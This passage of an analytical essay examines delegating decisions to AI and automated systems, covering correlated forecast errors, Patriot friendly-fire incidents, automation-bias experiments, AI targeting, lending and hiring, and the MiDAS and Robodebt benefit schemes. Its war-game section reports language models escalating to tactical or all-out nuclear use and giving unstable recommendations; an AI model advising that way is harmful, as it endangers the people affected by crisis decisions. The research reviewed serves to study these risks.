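Forecast accuracy may be the wrong target. In one experiment, a bakery that used AI to forecast the next day's sales made better forecasts and threw away less, but it also sold less. Suppose an unsold loaf costs the bakery €1 and a customer who finds an empty shelf costs it €2 in lost profit. The bakery should then bake enough to meet demand on two days out of three, which means more loaves than an unbiased forecast would suggest. Some of the optimism in planners' forecasts may be a sensible allowance for empty shelves, but it belongs in the decision about how much to bake. If a company adds the allowance there and keeps the forecast unbiased, it can tell whether its planners are poor forecasters or are guarding against empty shelves.

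### When many institutions use the same model

The comparisons so far have been within one institution, but a different problem appears when many institutions rely on the same AI. Suppose ten food importers each forecast the harvest with their own staff, and each is badly wrong one year in 20. If their mistakes are independent, at least five of them will be badly wrong in the same year only about once in 16,000 years. If they all switch to one AI that is badly wrong one year in 40, each importer makes half as many bad forecasts, but once in 40 years all ten are wrong together and the shops run short. An importer that looked only at its own record would see the improvement and miss the shared risk.

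Buying models from different AI companies may not make forecasts much more accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 past questions from Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models with that correlation would cut squared error by 15%, and adding more such models could never cut it by more than 23%. Spiro puts the usual correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate people would cut squared error by 53%.

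This contrast probably overstates the difference between models and people. The figure for people comes from earlier research, not from these questions. Luck also raises the correlation on yes-or-no questions, since everyone who gives an event a 30% chance misses by the same amount when it happens, even if they don't share faulty reasoning. The models also had no access to news, and systems that search for different evidence might differ more. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes some research that supports this, in which AI agents that received different evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more than agents that all saw the same evidence.

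Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth, and after accounting for that Spiro detected no separate influence. However, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled and were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Even before ChatGPT existed, people's errors varied across topics in a similar way to the models' errors, which suggests that the models may have learned some of their mistakes from people, though this finding is tentative because it rests on only five topics. If it holds, human reviewers would be least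 useful on the questions where the models make the same errors.

People can protect against shared errors only if they don't get their opinions from the shared model. Chakravorti and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the group's combined judgment worse, because it reduced the variety of views. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for a similar loss among their forecasters and found no consistent evidence of one. An institution can guard against this loss with little effort by recording people's forecasts before they see the AI's. The hybrid confirmation tree, described later, turns this idea into a full procedure. The institution could then calculate how strongly human and AI errors correlate and weight the two sets of forecasts accordingly.

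Independent forecasters are harder to justify to a finance director once the AI is more accurate than they are. An importer that employs them pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to the public in the one year when everyone else is wrong. Regulators or industry bodies should therefore take responsibility for preserving independent forecasts. They could require firms to report which models they rely on, and could pay for a few forecasts made without those models. The same concern applies to armed forces, whose war games increasingly involve a handful of similar models.

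## What happens when people and machines judge a possible attack?

An air-defence crew may never see a real attack in training or in peacetime service. When one seems to come, the crew has seconds or minutes to decide whether to fire, and the enemy may have disguised the attack as something harmless. The crew also gets poor feedback. Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they were right, but when a crew shoots down an aircraft, nobody sees what the aircraft would have done otherwise. This problem is known as selective labels.

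When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. A detector that recognised 99% of missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would have raised about 41 false alarms while detecting about nine real missiles.

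| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 41 |
| Total | 41,009 | 50 |

This detector is right 99.9% of the time, but 41 of its 50 alarms (82%) are false. Firing at every alarm would make sense only if letting a missile through were at least 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to mistake no more than about one in 4,600 friendly flights for a missile.

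The real Patriot batteries did better than that. US units fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. That is one mistake for every 20,500 flights, but also 18% of the targets they fired on.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot combines radar, computers and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system can't fire until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. (These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.) John Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's review of how Patriot crews work, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could tolerate a high risk of false alarms because a missed warhead might destroy a city. Patriot inherited this tolerance for false alarms but was used in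 skies full of friendly aircraft.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, and their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew checked for the electronic reply that identifies friendly aircraft, got none, and fired in self-defence. Both men in the Tornado died.

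The battery's crew had followed the rules, but the symbol was wrong. The computer defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted that definition. The aircraft's identification device had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery hadn't loaded a second set of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

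The computer had also used the missing reply to help classify the target. When the crew checked for a reply, they were therefore rechecking evidence that the symbol already reflected. They might have learned something new by calling headquarters or looking at another radar.

Official accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

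Commanders then left Patriot units in automatic mode but, as a safeguard, put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person made them ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." As Hawley tells it, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. One launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile but found and hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

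A human was in the loop for this second shootdown, since no missile could launch without someone's order. But the officer thought the order meant "get ready", when it actually allowed the system to fire.

The Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating the system manually. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, and the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that in a later test of improved software, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" and many of the same human errors reappeared.

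Manual control has its own risk, because ballistic missiles can arrive too fast for people to manage each step. The Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements with them as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. A rule that allowed automatic mode for ballistic missiles but required approval for anything that could be an aircraft wouldn't have saved the F-18's pilot, because the computer had classified the plane's track as a ballistic missile.

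### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had not been certain.

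Some invented numbers show why his doubts were reasonable. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. Even if the system never misses an attack, there is only about a 1% chance that an alarm is real. Suppose also that a false alarm is 50 times as likely as a real attack to show exactly five missiles. The chance that a five-missile alarm is real is then about 0.02%.

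The Patriot crew had a harder task than Petrov. He could compare the alarm with his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start and with a separate set of radars, while the crew had little information beyond the symbol and the missing reply. They also thought they were the target and could be killed if they waited.

Petrov's story is famous because he was right, and one success can't show that distrusting alarms is a good policy. He also didn't control any missiles, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

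People can also die when operators distrust a machine that is right. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

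### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Each of these disasters had several causes, so they can't show how often people trust a military adviser too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

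Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% for people with the highest scores. People also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and less often if they had done well during practice.

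The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. The 16% could reflect better judgment or a general reluctance to take advice. There is some evidence for better judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were more likely to end up with the right answer when the advice could make a difference (nearly 70%, compared with about 50%). But participants averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance. People who can't do a task have little basis for judging advice about it, so the results may not apply to trained crews.

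Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked only at easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets changed a right answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the figures were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

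Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that military education helps. It may, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task, with practice scores of 77% compared with the public's 52%. Adjusting for those scores should account for some of that difference, but the study can't separate the effect of training from everything else that distinguishes cadets from other young people.

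Both groups reportedly rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, which would mean that cadets were no better than the other group at accepting it. This figure is probably misleading. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds counted, so a 45% rate would mean that both groups rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who kept a right answer that the AI had agreed with. If so, the experiment provides good evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice, but almost none about whether they relied too little on right advice.

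### Language models in war games

Commanders also have to decide how to respond to an attack, and armed forces are exploring language models as advisers on these decisions. Researchers cannot stage a nuclear crisis as an experiment, so they use war games, in which players act as national leaders. Because war games have no correct answer, these studies measure how aggressive a model is and how closely it resembles human experts, rather than how accurate it is.

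*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulating such teams responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Players chose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more advanced models were less like the experts.

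On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities of protecting American lives, protecting the ships and avoiding escalation. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices. Their simulated discussions also had almost no real disagreement, so they would be a poor way for a commander to preview a debate among advisers.

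*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment, which found that all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that hadn't had the usual training on human feedback.

Newer models escalate too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other or against copies of themselves. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents made its chosen attack or threat more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

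GPT-5.2 changed the most under time pressure, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying for any system that might advise during a crisis, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison, and each had to end with a winner, which may have encouraged risky play.

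In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use when they asked models for single decisions. International relations experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and eight models, including GPT-5.2, recommended one of five responses to each. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

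Part of the gap comes from the two studies' different ways of counting. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9% chance of nuclear use per turn would add up to about 26% over a game. That is still far below 64%, so playing against an opponent, or some feature of Payne's rules, probably made the models more aggressive. A model that seems cautious in a single-question test could behave quite differently over a long crisis.

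Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time. All five recommendations agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so an officer who asks once and gets a confident recommendation can't tell whether the model would give the same one if asked again. Asking several times would at least reveal the disagreement. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical.

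None of these studies compared a human commander advised by a model with the commander alone and the model alone. They show that models can give aggressive or unstable advice, but not how often people would follow it.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Some military decisions do suit delegation. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or concentrate so much on a target that they fly into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over the controls and pulls the aircraft up. It acts without approval, though a conscious pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

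The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because the two counts stop at different dates. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of those pilots, a trainee who passed out in an F-16 and later met the engineers who had tested the system.

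Both counts come from organisations that helped develop the system, and they leave out crashes it failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups. The individual rescues are easier to assess than the laboratory's statement that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without it.

Patriot's automatic mode, like the system that pulls an aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground, acts faster than a person can. But Patriot has to judge targets that can move and disguise themselves, and an unnecessary launch can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, while an unnecessary pull-up usually loses a few seconds of flying. According to Air Combat Command, the designers also limited unnecessary pull-ups by requiring the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

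### Human review of AI-generated targets

Armed forces now use AI to help choose whom and what to attack. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. They also cite press reports that US forces relied on it heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, where it cut the time needed to get information to commanders from hours or days to minutes.

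These accounts establish that the system is in use and describe how fast it is, but they don't show how many of its suggested targets were wrong or how many of those errors people caught. Greater speed could give officers more time to check each target, or more targets to approve in the same time.

The evidence about Israel's war in Gaza is more disputed. Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers as saying that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied letting a machine identify targets and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

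Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept before a strike. They mention this only in a footnote and don't examine the evidence themselves, so the footnote doesn't settle the dispute.

If they are right, the main decision was where to set the cut-off, as it was for Kentucky's bail recommendations. A commander who accepts less certainty gets more targets and more mistaken ones, even if every reviewer follows the rules carefully. Investigators who looked only at how long reviewers spent on each name would miss the effect of the cut-off.

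By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. A draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 also calls on states to "detect, correct or mitigate" it as far as possible. Automation bias is difficult to detect in real strikes because the intelligence used to wrongly identify someone as a fighter may also be the only evidence about who died. Armed forces could learn more by planting false targets in exercises and comparing how many of them reviewers approve at different speeds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in AI agents' work in a similar way.

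## What happens when lenders, employers and benefit agencies let the system decide?

Some of the best evidence on delegated AI comes from lending. A car lender can check its decisions in a way that an air-defence crew can't, because it finds out within a few years which borrowers stopped paying. It also handles thousands of similar applications and can send them at random to people or software.

### Car loans

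Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared human underwriting with full automation at a large car lender, using 140,000 randomly assigned applications. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit each, and 6.8% fewer of them defaulted. If 10% of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, for example, about 9.3% of the software's would have.

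According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the human underwriters' results were much worse, while the software's stayed fairly steady. In a common form of partial delegation, software handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to people, which at this lender would have given underwriters the loans they handled worst.

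The gap was also wider where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, which economists call an agency problem. For example, an underwriter who wants to stay on good terms with a car dealer might approve a loan that falls just short of the lender's standards.

But profit is a narrow measure of success. The software's loans had higher interest rates, so borrowers may have paid for part of the gain. Profit per loan also leaves out the applicants the lender refused, some of whom might have repaid (the selective labels problem again). The experiment tested the software only in the conditions of the time, and a model trained on ordinary years could misjudge thousands of loans at once in a recession or a pandemic.

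### Letting lenders adjust the score

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the opposite change, giving people more control over a model. They worked with a company whose clients use its computer-generated credit scores every month to decide how much credit to offer. The company gave a random half of these clients a slider that let them build their own judgment into the score.

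*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that late payments fell by more and sales orders were larger when clients departed from the model's recommended credit limit. Clients chose when to depart from the model, so those cases may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. Still, this is evidence that people can improve on a credit model.

According to *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), staff at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, made loan decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have seen the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves. Comparing the three periods wouldn't show which arrangement was best, because the economy also changed, notably during the pandemic.

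*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines when this lender's officers added to profits beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned. Officers added less where there were agency problems and more when decisions drew on soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to record as data, such as an owner's reputation among neighbours.

That may explain why human judgment helped in these two studies but did harm in the car-loan experiment. A business that sells to a customer every month may hear that the customer is about to lose a big contract, and it loses its own money if the customer doesn't pay. An underwriter at a large car lender may know the borrower only from a file that the software can also read, and the employer bears any loss. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the underwriter's information overlaps more with the model's.

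How staff approach the advice may also matter. In another field experiment, by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Prompts to verify didn't help the students in Skitka's flight simulator, but they were busy flying, while a loan officer can usually stop and reread an application.

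### Overrides in hiring and restaurant inspection

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) gives a less favorable account of managers' overrides. It studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, where staff turnover matters a great deal. Managers saw the test results but could still hire whomever they liked. An earlier version of the paper covered 131 locations that adopted the test at different times, and found that the test made new workers stay about 15% longer.

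Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more frequently overruled the test hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour, which some of the firms recorded, and concluded that these managers were unlikely to be giving up longer stays in exchange for more productive workers. Like most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score, the managers seem to have acted on bias or mistaken hunches more often than on useful private knowledge.

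This finding is about managers' habits, and some individual overrides were surely right. A manager who overrules the test twice a year, each time because a former employer gave a damning reference, could do better than the test alone.

Overrides can also waste a good prediction without making anything worse. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in a city department that inspects restaurants. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other used machine learning and added customers' Yelp reviews. Both greatly improved predictions of where inspectors would find violations.

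The department's decisions didn't improve, however, because inspectors often ignored the rankings. They did so partly to serve the department's other goals, but Kim and colleagues found that ignoring the rankings didn't lead to better outcomes. A more sophisticated algorithm wouldn't have helped the department until it had settled who decides which restaurant to visit.

### AI interviewers

Some employers now delegate job interviews to AI but leave the hiring decision to people. In the terms Parasuraman and his co-authors used, this automates information gathering but not the choice of action.

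In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to work less well. Instead, job offers rose by 12%, the number of people who started work rose by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days rose by 17%. More offers alone could have meant lower standards. But starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, so the people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to last a month as those hired after a human one. The recruiters seem to have found more suitable people in the same pool. (A month is a short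 time, even in call centres.)

Nearly four in five applicants who had the choice picked an AI interviewer, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. eWeek also reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. The AI improved hiring, but it may have saved less labour than an employer would expect.

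### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. A contractor had recommended automation because staff were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud, which they thought too harsh. The ruling that records this, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, also explains how the system worked:

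1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with the quarterly wages their employers reported. If an employer gave no weekly figures, it divided the quarter's pay equally across all 13 weeks.
2. If someone had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter, MiDAS flagged possible fraud and sent a questionnaire. Many claimants got only a generic email telling them to check their online account.
3. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they didn't, MiDAS concluded that they had committed fraud intentionally.
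4. Some replies had the same result. Anyone who ticked "I needed the money" as a reason for claiming was guilty of fraud, even if they had just denied giving false information on purpose.
5. The agency demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. After 30 days without an appeal, it could start taking people's tax refunds and then their wages.

Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging her pay over all 13 weeks gives $400 a week, so she appears to have concealed income while on benefits, even though her claim was honest. If she has moved house and never sees the questionnaire, she is found guilty by default.

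In 2014, the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). It told one claimant who hadn't answered the questionnaire to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She said she hadn't known about the questionnaire, although someone had checked her online account 22 times before the agency reached its finding.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed its cases. It first reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

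| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% measures how often the agency accused someone of fraud without good grounds, not how often claimants were entitled to their money. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a missing reply. The unfounded accusations were still serious, because the penalty depended on intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing.

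The error rate was about half as high when investigators were involved, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, and they may have received clearer ones. Many investigators also had little room for judgment, because staff who made fraud findings used the same if-then rules as the computer. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, an interim review of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement reversed 47.5% of them, and the agency had averaged wages over a quarter in 72% of the reversed cases. Wage averaging therefore accounted for the reversal of about a third of the cases reviewed.

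The number of automatic decisions is disputed. The table implies that the computer alone decided 64% of the cases, while the court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". The smaller figure probably excludes every case that involved staff in any way, even if a clerk only opened the file or recorded that no reply had arrived and never considered whether the claimant was guilty.

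### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with employers' figures from the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If a person didn't explain a discrepancy, the department divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income. The public came to call the scheme Robodebt.

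This example applies the rule to two people who each earn A$26,000 in a year, receive benefits for 13 fortnights and report no income in those fortnights. For simplicity, the full benefit in the example is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Work pattern | 13 fortnights at A$2,000, then no work | 26 fortnights at A$1,000 |
| Real income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
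| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Average income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt according to the averaging rule | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The rule gives Ben and Ana the same debt because it uses only the yearly total, even though Ben concealed his wages and Ana told the truth. With the scheme's 10% penalty, Ana would owe A$6,435. Her pattern of work isn't unusual. In 2014, about 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

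For years, the department had matched its records against tax data and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers took the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if that didn't settle the matter, required their employers to provide detailed pay records. The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt describes this process in its overview, reproduced in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

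Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three years with as little staff involvement as possible, because the predicted savings depended on it. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, whereas its officers used to review 20,000 files a year.

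Many people never replied, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. Deanna Amato's letters went to an old address, and she didn't know about her A$2,754 debt until the government had taken her tax refund. In her test case in November 2019, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for the debt, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019).

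The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. In 2017, officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose investigation then found that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

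The scheme also failed to save money. The Australian Greens, a political party, report on their page *Robodebt* that the government had claimed A$1.7 billion from about 453,000 people but was A$565 million worse off after refunds and other costs. The page attributes the net cost to the Royal Commission.

### Would people have applied the same rule?

One reply is that Robodebt is weak evidence about delegation, because the fault lay in the averaging rule and people could have applied it just as badly. Good evidence supports this. The department, now Services Australia, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" as the first version of the scheme. Staff handled those cases in 2015 and used averaging to raise debts when people didn't respond. Michigan's staff averaged wages too. Services Australia also unlawfully spread some people's earnings across fortnights under a separate practice called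 income apportionment, as the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains, so abolishing Robodebt didn't end bad averaging.

A human reviewer is therefore little protection if their job is to apply the rule. Officers who reviewed files before 2015 made fewer such mistakes because they had to look for evidence of what people had actually earned each fortnight. A computer could have followed a similar rule, under which a discrepancy could become a debt only if there were fortnightly pay records.

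But the reply leaves out how much harm a bad rule can do once applying it takes almost no staff time. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years to get through the 866,857 discrepancies, and would have started with the ones most likely to be real overpayments. Limited staff time had kept the department to its strongest cases. Michigan's contractor likewise saw the staff's reluctance to accuse people as an obstacle, when it was also a safeguard.

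People who handle individual files may also notice when a rule is producing wrong results. In early 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor repeatedly warned her supervisor and an internal help desk about debts based on averaged income, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The robodebt scheme still expanded later that year. An institution loses such warnings when nobody reads the files, but they only help if the people in charge are willing to hear them.

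### Why the lenders did better than the benefit agencies

The car lender judged its software by whether borrowers repaid, which would have exposed a bad model. The benefit agencies had no comparable measure. They treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt or fraud, so someone whose letter went to an old address looked like a cheat. The amount of money recovered couldn't reveal these mistakes either, because frightened people sometimes pay debts they don't owe.

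A lender also has a strong reason to stop its model from approving people who can't repay, because it loses money on those loans. A benefit agency that wrongly demands A$5,850, by contrast, gains money at the claimant's expense, at least until a court intervenes. Lenders have less reason to worry about wrongly refusing people, because the profit they miss is small and they don't see it, even though the applicant may lose the car they need to get to work. There is much stronger evidence that automated lending works for lenders than that it works for the people they turn down.

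Both governments could refund money, but slowly. Michigan's claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). By then, some had gone bankrupt. Unlike a refused borrower, who can try another lender the next day, a benefit claimant has no other agency to turn to.

Appeals did little to contain the damage. In Michigan, people appealed in only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud cases, or 7%. Judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016, so appeals weren't hopeless, but many claimants learned of the accusation only after the 30 days allowed for an appeal had passed. In Australia, the Commissioner wrote of the "ineffectiveness" of the Ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and other watchdogs in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A successful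 appeal corrects one person's debt, but unless the agency then checks whether the rule is wrong, it will make the same mistake with the next person.

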